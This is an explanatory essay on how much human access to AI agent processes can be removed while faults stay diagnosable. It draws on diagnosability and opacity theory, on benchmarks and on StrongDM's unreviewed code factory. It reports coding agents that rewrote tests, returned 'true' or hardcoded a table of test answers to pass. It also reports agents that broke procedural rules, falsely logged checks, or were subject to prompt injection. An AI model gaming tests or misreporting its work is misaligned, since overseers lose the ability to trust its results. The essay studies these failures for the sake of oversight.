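# Reducing human access to AI-run processes while keeping the ability to diagnose and evaluate them

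## What human access consists of and why it is removed

An AI-run process is a sequence of steps that one or more AI systems choose and carry out without a person approving each step. Companies now handle customer service, software work and other routine business this way. Human access to such a process is a person's ability to observe it (see its inputs, steps or internal state) or intervene in it (pause, change or stop it). Many of these processes run with few people watching, and engineers have built some so that nobody, including the owners of the machines, can look inside. There are good reasons to limit access, but people also use it to find faults, explain them and measure how often they happen, and some kinds of access matter much more for that work than others.

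### A refund paid on day 43

For example, an online shop might hand its refund claims to an agent, an AI system that can use software tools. The agent is built around a language model, a program that reads and writes text. For each claim, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the shop's written policy, and pays or declines. It then writes a short note to its memory, a file it keeps between sessions. The policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery, or later if the goods are faulty. One customer asks for a refund 43 days after delivery because she no longer likes the coat, and the agent pays her $80.

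Anyone who knows the policy can see that the payment is wrong, but the shop's accounts would show the same $80 for any of five possible causes. The order database may have returned the wrong delivery date. The agent may have fetched last year's policy, which allowed 60 days, or it may have had the right date and policy and miscounted. The customer's message may have contained an instruction to treat the claim as approved (security researchers call this prompt injection). Or an old note in the agent's memory may have classed all coats from this supplier as faulty.

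### Watching and stepping in

A person may be able to observe a process without being able to intervene in it, or the reverse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as both monitoring a system and intervening when the overseer sees a risk. It adds that intervening requires enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. An organisation that gives its staff responsibility without control creates an illusion of human control. This is the position of a clerk who oversees refunds but cannot stop one. A clerk who can stop refunds but cannot see the claims is hardly better off, because she has no way of knowing when to step in.

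People can intervene in finer ways than stopping the whole process. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) sorts interventions by how much mental effort they take. Interrupting a process for a while or rejecting one decision takes little, while taking over the work or temporarily changing the system's data, thresholds or rules takes more. At the shop that might mean holding the claim, overruling the refund, or making every payment above $50 wait for a week. Herrmann also treats intervention as a way to learn. In his example, a plant operator with a spare pump ready deliberately ignores an automatic warning that a pump will fail, to find out whether the prediction is correct. People who can no longer intervene cannot run tests like this, so they lose some means of diagnosis.

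Access also depends on timing, because much of what a person can see while a process runs does not survive afterwards. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how fast it decays. Activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, come first because the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. The assembled text in front of the model (instructions, policy, customer's message, memory notes) usually disappears with the request too, unless someone logs it. Logs last if someone switched them on. A document store or an agent's memory lasts but keeps changing, so the note about coats may be gone by the time anyone looks. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and the data behind them last longest. These usually stay with the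 developer, so the people an incident first affects often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

### Who can reach what

The customer, like any user, sees a reply and receives some money. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares such access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because the user can use the system without learning enough about its design to copy or alter it. The shop is the operator and holds the logs, the policy file and the agent's memory. If it rents the model from another company, it cannot look inside the model. If it also rents the machines, their owner is an operator too. The developer, which trained the model, holds the weights and the training data but may never see the shop's policy file.

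Outside auditors' access to the most advanced AI systems still depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and in practice it often amounts to sending queries and reading the answers. Auditors also have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

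Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how an investigator's access affects what they can conclude. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider can trace the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator can show that the behaviour was harmful and systematic but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The confidence grades are only illustrative, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a body of real investigations. But access limits what each party can conclude regardless of the grades, and this applies to developers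 too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in a controlled test, so even the party with the deepest technical access has an incomplete view.

Specialists commonly speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues use the term for access that includes some of the model's internals, such as activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but no internals. It is safer to name what a person can access than to rely on these terms. One such thing is the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts.

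| What a person can reach | What it can reveal about the $80 refund | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | The agent paid on day 43 against a 30-day limit; over many claims, how often it pays wrongly | Which of the five causes was at work |
| Actions and tool results | The delivery date the database returned, the policy version the agent fetched, the notes and messages it read | Whether the agent relied on a particular item, or had everything right and misjudged |
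| Chain of thought | A miscount of the days, or an appeal to the note about coats | Whether the written reasoning matches what produced the decision |
| Activations and weights | Signs that the model registered the claim as late, or that training left it inclined to approve | Whether the database or the policy file was at fault; the signs are also hard to interpret |
| Live controls | Whether the decision changes when someone corrects the date or deletes the note; they also let a person stop the next payment | What happened in the original run, unless someone recorded it |

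A trace of a run consists of its actions, tool results and any recorded reasoning, in chronological order. A higher level of access in the table is not always more useful. For example, if the database returned the wrong date, the tool results are enough to show the error, and examining the activations is unnecessary.

Experiments on audits support the same conclusion. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing capacity. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups alike, queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals. For detecting that a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive.

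### Easy to evaluate, hard to diagnose

A fault is whatever in a process produces the wrong behaviour, such as a stale policy file or a misleading note. Evaluation measures how well or safely a process performs, whether or not anyone knows why. Diagnosis finds which step, component or condition caused a fault. Debugging is diagnosis followed by a repair and a check that the repair worked.

The refund agent is easy to evaluate. The shop writes a thousand test claims to which it knows the right answers, runs the agent on them and compares the payments. If 40 are wrong, the error rate is 4 percent. The shop can measure this without reading any of the agent's work. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, works similarly. Each task allows exactly one outcome under a written policy, the agent cannot see the answer key, and the score depends on the final state of a database and the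 agent's messages to the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts the comparison of database states as a strength because it leaves no room for subjective judgement.

Suppose the shop wants to fix the 40 errors and has only the payments as evidence. Any of the five causes, or a mixture of them, would produce these errors. Each cause has a different remedy: correct the database, replace the policy file, delete a note, screen incoming messages, or buy a better model. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, by Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) at the company Deepchecks, makes the same point about agent benchmarks in general. Developers can learn from a score for the end result whether an agent failed, but not where or why.

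Evaluation is this easy only when the outcome is all that matters. Two agents can file the same dispute over a bank payment and leave identical dispute records, even though one of them omitted a notice that American banking rules require. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields, for a total of 840 runs. The agent reached the right outcome in 69 percent of runs but also followed the required procedure in only 14 percent, so four out of five runs that an outcome check would have accepted had broken a rule.

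Other tests find the same gap, though its size varies. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores on a later version of τ-bench. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, reports violations in 254 of 921 runs that reached every required outcome. Some of the difference probably comes from how strict the graders are. Yu and colleagues fail a run for a single lapse of any severity, and one of the recurring violations in *Willful Disobedience* is an agent adding two prices in its text when the rules told it to call a calculator. The lapses in *BABA-Bench* look more serious, since 164 of those 254 runs lacked a necessary permission. They are also not limited to weak models. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks and broke a rule in 36 percent of the runs it completed. An evaluator who cares about procedure therefore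 needs the trace, even if she has no interest in causes.

### Why people remove access

The most familiar reason to remove human access is to protect private data. Refund claims contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. Google promises that nobody except the user, not even Google, can access the data processed by *Private AI Compute*, its cloud service for running AI models on personal data.

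Developers worry more about trade secrets and security. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator may be able to work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities (the scores it gives to possible next words). They also note that an evaluator who can retrain the model and examine its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker.

Some operators want to prove that nobody interferes with the AI's decisions. A customer who suspects the shop of secretly blocking valid refunds has more reason for trust if the shop cannot alter what the agent decides. This justifies removing only the ability to intervene, so the shop could still let everyone watch.

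The volume of material also makes human oversight difficult. *AgentFixer* (2026), a paper on automatic tools for finding faults in agent systems, mentions a 200-megabyte log containing one failed execution, which is about thirty million words if it is all plain text. Herrmann expects that people who live and work among many automated processes will have neither the capacity nor the time to oversee each in detail.

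Finally, human access can spoil the measurements it is meant to support. A held-out test, which the system could not see while it worked, loses its value once the answers leak to the system or its builders. Similarly, if developers reward a model for a chain of thought that reads well to them, the text may become more presentable without any change in the model's behaviour.

### Forbidden, impossible or unused

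A rule that forbids access leaves the means of access in place. The shop may bar its clerks from opening customers' messages, and the software company StrongDM runs a "software factory" in which AI agents write the code and a company rule bars people from reviewing it. People can break such a rule, and someone with authority can lift it after an accident. Outside investigators mostly run into limits of this kind. Three researchers examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved. The model's owner could have let them.

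Some systems make human access technically impossible. Shevlane distinguishes procedural controls, such as vetting users, from controls that developers build into the software. He writes about users of AI systems, but the distinction applies equally well to a company's own staff. Apple, for example, designed its *Private Cloud Compute* without any privileged interface that would let its engineers bypass the privacy protections. Customers therefore no longer have to rely on the company's good behaviour, but the company also cannot make an exception when it has an excellent reason to look.

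Unused access is the most common condition and the easiest to reverse. The shop keeps its traces, and although nobody reads them, somebody can after a complaint, as long as the traces survive. If the shop deletes them after 30 days, the agent overwrites its note about coats and the developer replaces the model, access becomes impossible even though nobody forbade it. If the question about the $80 comes up two months later, the shop's own engineers may have no more access than if someone had sealed the machine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped link between each observed behaviour and the exact model version and settings that produced it, because an investigator who arrives late without a copy of the model usually cannot check that she is examining the right one.

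## Working out which observations can be dropped

Control engineers faced a similar problem with heating systems, which have few sensors and parts that are often hard to reach. They wanted to know in advance whether those sensors would reveal a stuck valve or a dead pump. Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan formalized this question in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995). Their first example was a heating system with six components and two sensors, according to *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (2018) by Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis. The theory covers any process that moves through distinct steps, so the shop can use it to work out which parts of the refund agent's trace it can drop.

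### Runs, records and certainty

A discrete-event system changes state whenever an event occurs. Σ is the set of all its events, a run is a sequence of events, and L is the set of all runs the system can produce. Engineers usually describe L with an automaton, a diagram in which each arrow between states stands for an event.

An observer sees only some of the events, the observable subset Σₒ. The projection P turns a run into the observer's record by erasing every event outside Σₒ and keeping the others in order. In symbols, if a run s continues with an event σ, then P(sσ) = P(s)σ when σ is in Σₒ, and P(sσ) = P(s) when it is not. For an observer who sees only "read" and "pay":

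P(read, check, pay, note) = read, pay

The fault is an event f outside Σₒ, because an observable fault would need no diagnosis. To find out whether f has occurred, the observer considers every run in L that would produce the record she has. She can be certain that f occurred if and only if all of those runs contain it.

The fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, for every run s ending in f and every continuation t of at least n events:

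every run ω in L with P(ω) = P(st) contains f

Whenever the fault occurs, the observer becomes certain that it did within at most n later events. The same n must hold however the fault arose and whatever happened next.

### An agent that stops checking

Suppose the refund agent handles every claim in four steps. It reads the message, checks the claim against the policy to decide the amount, pays, and writes a note. The fault occurs at some point between two claims, and from then on the agent skips the check.

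If the shop can see all four steps, it is certain of the fault two events after it occurs, so n = 2. The next claim after the fault produces "read, pay", and no correct run contains a payment directly after a read.

Now suppose the shop hides the check, perhaps because it quotes from customers' medical letters. The record for every claim is then "read, pay, note", both before and after the fault. However long the faulty agent works, a correct agent could have left the same record, so no value of n is large enough. Neither a more skilled analyst nor an AI investigator (an AI system that reads records and reports to people) could detect the fault from these records, because the projection has removed the only difference between the two agents' records.

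Evidence can also come from outside the agent's work. Suppose an agent that skips the check sometimes pays too little, and only underpaid customers complain. If a complaint always arrives by the end of the tenth faulty claim, the fault is diagnosable again even though the check remains hidden. A faulty claim has three events, so the shop may have to wait for 30 events plus the complaint, which makes n = 31. The medical letters stay private, but the shop may handle ten claims badly before it learns that anything is wrong.

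Real complaints are less dependable. If each faulty claim has an independent 2% chance of drawing a complaint, a faulty run of any length could pass without one and look like a correct run. The fault is therefore not diagnosable under the strict definition, which ignores probability. But the probability of no complaint is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, over 150 faulty claims, and about 0.2% over 300. On average, the first complaint comes with the fiftieth faulty claim.

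*Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems* (Thorsley and Teneketzis, 2005) introduced two weaker conditions for systems whose events have probabilities. A-diagnosability still requires the observer to be certain when she declares a fault, but lets her miss some faults for a while. For every ε > 0, there must be a number N such that, N or more events after the fault, the probability that she is still uncertain is below ε. The 2% complaints meet this condition. With ε at 5%, N is about 450 events, or 150 claims.

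The other condition, AA-diagnosability, also allows false alarms. Suppose customers complain about 0.5% of claims even when the agent works correctly. A single complaint then doesn't prove a fault, but complaints are four times as common under the faulty agent, so evidence accumulates. Ten complaints in 500 claims multiply the odds that the agent was faulty throughout, rather than correct throughout, by about 600. AA-diagnosability requires only that the observer can push the probability of a fault above whatever threshold she has chosen, with the chance of failing to do so shrinking toward zero. *Failure diagnosis and prognosis in stochastic discrete-event and cyber-physical systems*, a dissertation, shows that a form of stochastic diagnosability is exactly the condition under which a detector can achieve any desired rates of missed faults and false alarms.

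### Looking for a twin

Engineers can easily work out by hand that hiding the check is a mistake. For larger systems, they need a procedure, and the standard one is to search for a faulty run and a correct run that leave the same record.

To check whether a fault is diagnosable, a computer compares two copies of the refund agent. The left copy may develop the fault, and the right copy never does. The copies must produce every visible event together, but a hidden event changes the state of only one copy. The computer lists every pair of states that the copies can reach together under these rules. If it finds a loop in which the left copy is already faulty and keeps running, the two copies can go on forever with identical records, so the fault is not diagnosable. If there is no such loop, the fault is diagnosable.

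With the check visible, both copies read a claim. The left copy is then ready to pay, but the right copy cannot pay until it has checked, and it cannot check because the left copy no longer produces that event. The pair is stuck, so no twin exists. With the check hidden, the right copy makes its check unobserved, and both copies then pay and write their notes, which completes the loop.

Sampath's original test used a diagnoser, an automaton that tracks the set of states the process might be in, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially. The two-copy test only has to track pairs of states. The refund agent has seven states, four before the fault and three after it, which gives at most 28 pairs. Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *Polynomial-time verification of diagnosability of partially observed discrete-event systems*, call the paired automaton a verifier. Another group had published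 the same idea a year earlier, and engineers now commonly call that version the twin plant.

The test takes a lot of computation when many processes interact. Ten agents with seven states each have about 280 million joint states. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) classifies the problem for such composite systems as PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

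Taking probabilities into account gives the shop a more suitable condition, A-diagnosability, but makes testing harder. The two-copy test rejects the 2% complaints because it finds a silent twin, however improbable. To establish A-diagnosability, an engineer has to show that at every point after the fault some revealing event is still possible, which means comparing the faulty run with all its correct twins at once. An earlier paper had offered a fast algorithm for this, but Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2014), in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*, found an error in it and proved that this problem is also PSPACE-complete, even for a single system.

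### Choosing what to keep

Once the shop has a test, it can try hiding different steps. The table counts events from the fault to the point where the shop is certain.

| What the shop can see | Record of a correct agent | Record after the fault | Events until certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | read, check, pay, note | read, pay, note | 2 |
| Check and pay | check, pay, check, pay | pay, pay | 2 |
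| Check and note | check, note, check, note | note, note | 3 |
| Read and check | read, check, read, check | read, read | 4 |
| Read, pay and note | read, pay, note | read, pay, note | Never |
| Check alone | check, check | Nothing further | Never, because the agent may simply be between claims |
| Complaints alone, if one always comes within ten claims | Nothing | complaint | At most 31 |

The check is useful only alongside another step that shows the agent is still working. The shop can drop any two of the other three steps and still find the fault. If complaints are certain, it can hide the agent's work entirely.

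Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than testing a given one. A process with 30 kinds of event has more than a billion possible sets of visible events. Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved that the problem is NP-complete in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*. A method that solved it quickly in every case would therefore also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted such methods for decades. For the related task of choosing sensors to control a system, there is most likely no fast method that always comes even close to the best answer, according to *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006).

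The shop can settle for a set of visible events that can't be reduced further, even if it isn't the smallest possible. It can go through the 30 events one at a time, hide each one, run the test, and restore the event if the test fails. One pass is enough because making another event visible never destroys diagnosability, so an event that had to be restored can't be dropped later. The result depends on the order. In the refund example where complaints are certain, a shop that hides complaints first ends up with two visible events, the check and one other step, while a shop that hides the four steps first needs only the complaints. It makes sense to start with the events the shop most wants to hide.

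The shop can also vary what it observes over time. Yin and Lafortune's *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems* gives policies for switching sensors on and off while the system runs. If the shop records the check on every tenth claim, it still discovers a permanent fault within ten claims and exposes only a tenth of the letters. Sampling works less well when an agent skips the check occasionally, because the shop may learn that skips happen without learning which customers they affected.

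It may also be possible to split the observations between two parties. The policy service could log only checks and the bank only payments. The fault can't be detected from either log alone, but anyone who merges them in the right order will find two payments with no check between them. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* gives a formal example of two observers who can diagnose a fault only together.

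Finally, the shop can redesign the process. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, argue that designing the controller separately from the diagnosis may make faults harder to diagnose, and they design the two together. Similarly, the policy service could issue a receipt number for each check, and the shop could store that number with the payment. The check and the medical letter could then stay hidden, since a payment without a receipt number would prove the fault.

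### Hiding a secret without hiding the fault

Computer security researchers study the opposite requirement, called opacity. An observer who knows how the system works must never become sure that the system is in a secret state. For every run t that ends in a secret state, there must be a run s that ends in a non-secret state and produces the same observations, P(s) = P(t). Lafortune and colleagues paraphrase this as "plausible deniability". *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) surveys stricter versions, in which the observer must also never become sure that the system was in a secret state earlier or that it will enter one.

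Diagnosability and opacity both depend on which runs look alike, and Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability. A fault is not diagnosable if some faulty runs look correct indefinitely, and it is opaque if every faulty run looks correct. With the check hidden and no complaints, the refund fault is opaque. With 2% complaints, it is neither opaque nor diagnosable in the strict sense, because complaints expose some faulty runs but not others.

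Hiding a secret must also hide a fault if proof of the fault would also prove the secret, but not otherwise. Suppose the shop wants to keep secret which claims involve a medical condition, and the agent runs a special check on those claims. The shop can log both the special and the ordinary checks as "check". An outsider can then see a skipped check as easily as before, but can't tell a medical claim from an ordinary one, provided nothing else in the log differs between them. Deleting both kinds of check from the log would protect the secret no better and would hide the fault.

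Sometimes no single record can both keep a secret and let people diagnose a fault. A shop that fears fraud may want to hide whether its agent is checking claims at all, because a fraudster who knew the checks had stopped would send in dozens of false claims. But anyone who can diagnose that fault knows the secret. The shop therefore has to give different people different views, or keep the secret only for a limited time. *Enforcing Opacity in Discrete Event Systems via Delayed Observations* (2026) studies systems in which observations arrive late. If the shop releases its log a week late, it has time to repair the fault before a fraudster learns about it, but an auditor who relies on the same log also learns about it a week late.

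Yin describes a method in which the system decides after each event whether to broadcast it, so as to release as much as possible without ever revealing a secret. This suits a company that wants outsiders to be able to find faults without learning the secret. However, verifying that a secret is safe is harder than verifying that a fault is diagnosable. An analyst can show that a fault may stay hidden by finding one pair of runs that produce the same observations, but to show that a secret leaks, the analyst must find a secret run and rule out every non-secret run that might match it. Checking that a secret is safe, known as opacity checking, is PSPACE-hard even for a single system.

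Opacity is also a weak guarantee in practice. The basic definition only requires that an observer can't be certain of the secret, so the secret counts as safe even if the observer is 99% sure of it. Researchers have developed probabilistic versions of opacity for this reason. Differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group, limits how much anyone can learn about one person.

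### Where language-model agents fit and where they do not

All of these tests assume that L is complete, but nobody can write down all of L for an agent built on a language model. The model can produce any text, and its next step may depend on its entire input, including a customer's message that no engineer anticipated. A fault might therefore pass a test for diagnosability only because L is missing a correct run that would produce the same observations.

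Negative results hold up much better. An engineer can show that a record is insufficient by producing one faulty run and one correct run that leave the same record, without modeling everything else the agent might do. The five possible causes of the $80 refund on day 43 all leave the same entry in the accounts, so no investigator, human or AI, can tell from the accounts alone which one occurred, however capable they are. A company that plans to remove access can begin by listing the faults it most fears and checking whether a correct run could leave the same record as any of them.

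Engineers can also make the model more accurate by restricting the agent. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a paper on industrial automation, uses finite state machines as operating envelopes. The language model proposes a sequence of states, and the software checks it against the permitted transitions and has it corrected where necessary. If the shop's payment software accepted only certain sequences of tool calls, engineers could analyse those sequences with the two-copy test, although the automaton would not include the language model's reasons for each call. For agents with more freedom, engineers have to build a model from records. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, covers work on standard event models for calls, delegation and costs, which let engineers compare agents' actions with the prescribed process.

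Sampath's method also requires engineers to name the faults first, such as a valve sticking open or closed. For agents, the lists come from failures that have already happened. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure based on experts' reading of execution traces from multi-agent systems. Engineers can avoid listing faults by describing correct behaviour and counting every departure from it as a fault. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) notes that they can convert such a specification into the usual form. The rule "no payment without a check" catches a skipped check whether a poisoned message or a bad memory note caused it, but it does not catch an agent that checks every claim and miscounts the days.

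Some recent work measures diagnosability by experiment instead of proving it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 traces from five agent systems with ten types of injected fault, along with some fault-free traces for comparison. The researchers removed the markers of the injected faults and asked language models to name and locate each fault. The models did poorly, though they did better on some faults when they could compare the trace with a matching reference run. A model may fail because the trace lacks the evidence or because the model overlooked it. The two-copy test can distinguish these cases, but only for systems with a known L. Like the older theory, the benchmark covers only faults chosen in advance.

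The basic theory also assumes that the record is accurate. *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations* (Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia, 2008) drops this assumption because sensors in nuclear facilities sometimes miss an event or report the wrong one. Suppose the shop's log loses 1% of checks at random. Even a hundred missing checks would not prove the fault, because a correct agent could have left the same log by chance. So even A-diagnosability fails, but AA-diagnosability still holds because the chance of losing three checks in a row is one in a million.

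That figure depends on the losses being independent. If the logging service crashes for an afternoon, the records of every check from that afternoon disappear together, and a correct agent appears to have skipped them all. An agent built on a language model may also write "checked against policy" in its own log without having opened the policy. A log entry that the agent produces regardless of what it did is no more useful than a hidden event. The shop should therefore take its record of the check from the policy service, which registers a request only when the agent makes one.

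## Testing results when nobody reads the work

When nobody reads an agent's records, people can still judge its work by the results, as the shop did with its thousand test claims. This approach matters most in software development, where agents can produce more code than anyone has time to read. A good result is stronger evidence if the agent couldn't tailor its work to the tests, and the more faults the tests would have caught.

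### A software factory without code review

StrongDM, which runs the software factory, sells software that controls which employees may use which systems. A fault in such software could let the wrong person into a company's files. Justin McCarthy, the chief technology officer, explained the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), where he gives two rules, that people must not write the code and must not review it.

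At StrongDM, people specify the software's purpose, the situations it has to handle and the limits it has to respect. Agents then write the code, run it and revise it until it passes. At first the team used ordinary tests, and the agents took shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which makes a piece of code report success whatever has happened. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code, because the tests were in the same codebase.

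The team then switched to scenarios. A scenario is a story about a user completing a task from beginning to end, such as a new employee getting access to a shared folder. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase so the agents can't see them while working. A language model judges the runs, and the company calls the resulting score "satisfaction", which is the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If the agents run 50 scenarios 20 times each and the judge approves 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%.

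StrongDM's software has to work with other companies' services, which limit how many requests a tester can send, so the team had agents build imitations of Okta (a service that manages employees' logins), Jira, Slack and three Google services. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team starts from a service's published interface and the odd cases it has observed, then compares the imitation with the live service until it finds no more differences. The company says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations, including failures too dangerous to cause on a live service.

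All of this is the company's own account. McCarthy gives no defect rate. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes a demonstration he saw in October 2025, when the team already had working imitations and a swarm of simulated users. He gives no defect figures either, and no independent audit of the code appears to be public.

General figures on AI-written code help little in judging StrongDM's unreviewed software. ITPro's *Software teams should take a leaf out of manufacturers books* cites a claim by Faros, which sells engineering analytics, that teams now report 54% more bugs per developer than before they used AI. Those teams don't necessarily work like StrongDM, and a developer who delivered twice as much code with 54% more bugs would have fewer bugs per line. Nobody outside StrongDM can yet say whether its unreviewed software is better or worse than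 reviewed software.

### What happens to visible tests

A set of tests checks a sample of what a program has to do. If a programmer writes the program without aiming at those tests, passing them is evidence that the rest of it works too. An agent that keeps revising its code until the visible tests pass may fit the code to those tests and get the rest wrong.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how often this happens. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). For each task the agents received a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers kept back another 93 tests per task on average. These combined the same features, as real users would, and added no new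 requirements. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might ask for all three in one query. The researchers then calculated:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in size, although size was only a rough predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

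One task was to write a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a machine. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Instead of compiling a program, its code looked the program up in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that selected among the attempts kept the table because its visible score was higher.

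Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores "reward hacking", which seems too broad, because an agent may have tried and failed at something difficult. Either way, a customer who relies on the visible score will overestimate how well the software works.

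Adding more visible tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap between visible and held-out scores. When the researchers let the agents see tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It had passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, yet it scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. It compiled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, an error the standard collection had never tested for.

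Stronger models and more precise specifications may close the gap, at least for small programs. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services five times each, and all 15 programs passed every hidden test. The programs were far smaller than the SpecBench tasks with the largest gaps.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Held-out tests can also miss faults. Engineers measure how many by planting faults on purpose, a technique called mutation testing. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* uses the example of a refund program that must get a manager's approval for any refund above $500. An engineer removes the approval check and runs the tests. If they all still pass, none of them covers the rule. The engineer repeats this with many small changes and calculates:

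mutation score = faults caught ÷ (faults caught + faults missed)

Changes that don't affect the program's behaviour are excluded, since no test could catch them. An agent can plant the faults and run the tests, so the method can be used even under a rule against human code review.

Even widely used programming libraries can have tests that miss many faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that, in recently changed code, existing tests caught 58.6% of the planted faults in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. The researchers also had language models write new tests for code that already contained a planted fault. A substantial fraction of these tests passed only if the code kept its faulty behaviour, so repairing the fault would make them fail.

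In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) use planted faults to look directly for gaps in a program's tests. They show a language model the program and its tests and ask it to plant a fault that none of the tests catch. Each time the model succeeds, the engineers know they need to write another test.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the shop runs the refund agent on 300 test claims and finds no wrong payment. If the agent gets a share p of claims wrong, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% for p = 1% and lower for any larger p, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n.

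This calculation assumes the shop would notice every wrong payment. To check that, the shop could replace the correct payment with a wrong one in 50 other runs and count how many its checker flags. If it flags 80% of them, the chance of finding an error in a run is 0.8p instead of p. The 300 clean runs then show that 0.8p is at most about 1%, so p is at most about 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%.

| Share of wrong results the checker catches | Bound after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a 1% bound |
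|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 375 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 16% | 6.3% | 1,900 |
| 2% | 50% | 15,000 |

The share in the first column is the chance of noticing an error in a single run. A mutation score is only a proxy for it, because it counts the faults that a whole set of tests catches. The share also has a margin of error. If the checker catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true share could be as low as 66%, which would raise the bound to 1.5%.

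Test runs can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten claims repeated 30 times each, and the agent always gets certain kinds of claim wrong. The shop then has only ten independent observations, and the bound rises to about 26%. Similarly, StrongDM's thousands of scenarios an hour are useful only to the extent that they differ, and an error in the imitation of Okta would affect every scenario that relies on that imitation. The test claims also have to resemble the real ones, so the bound doesn't apply when a fraudster searches for a kind of claim that the agent mishandles.

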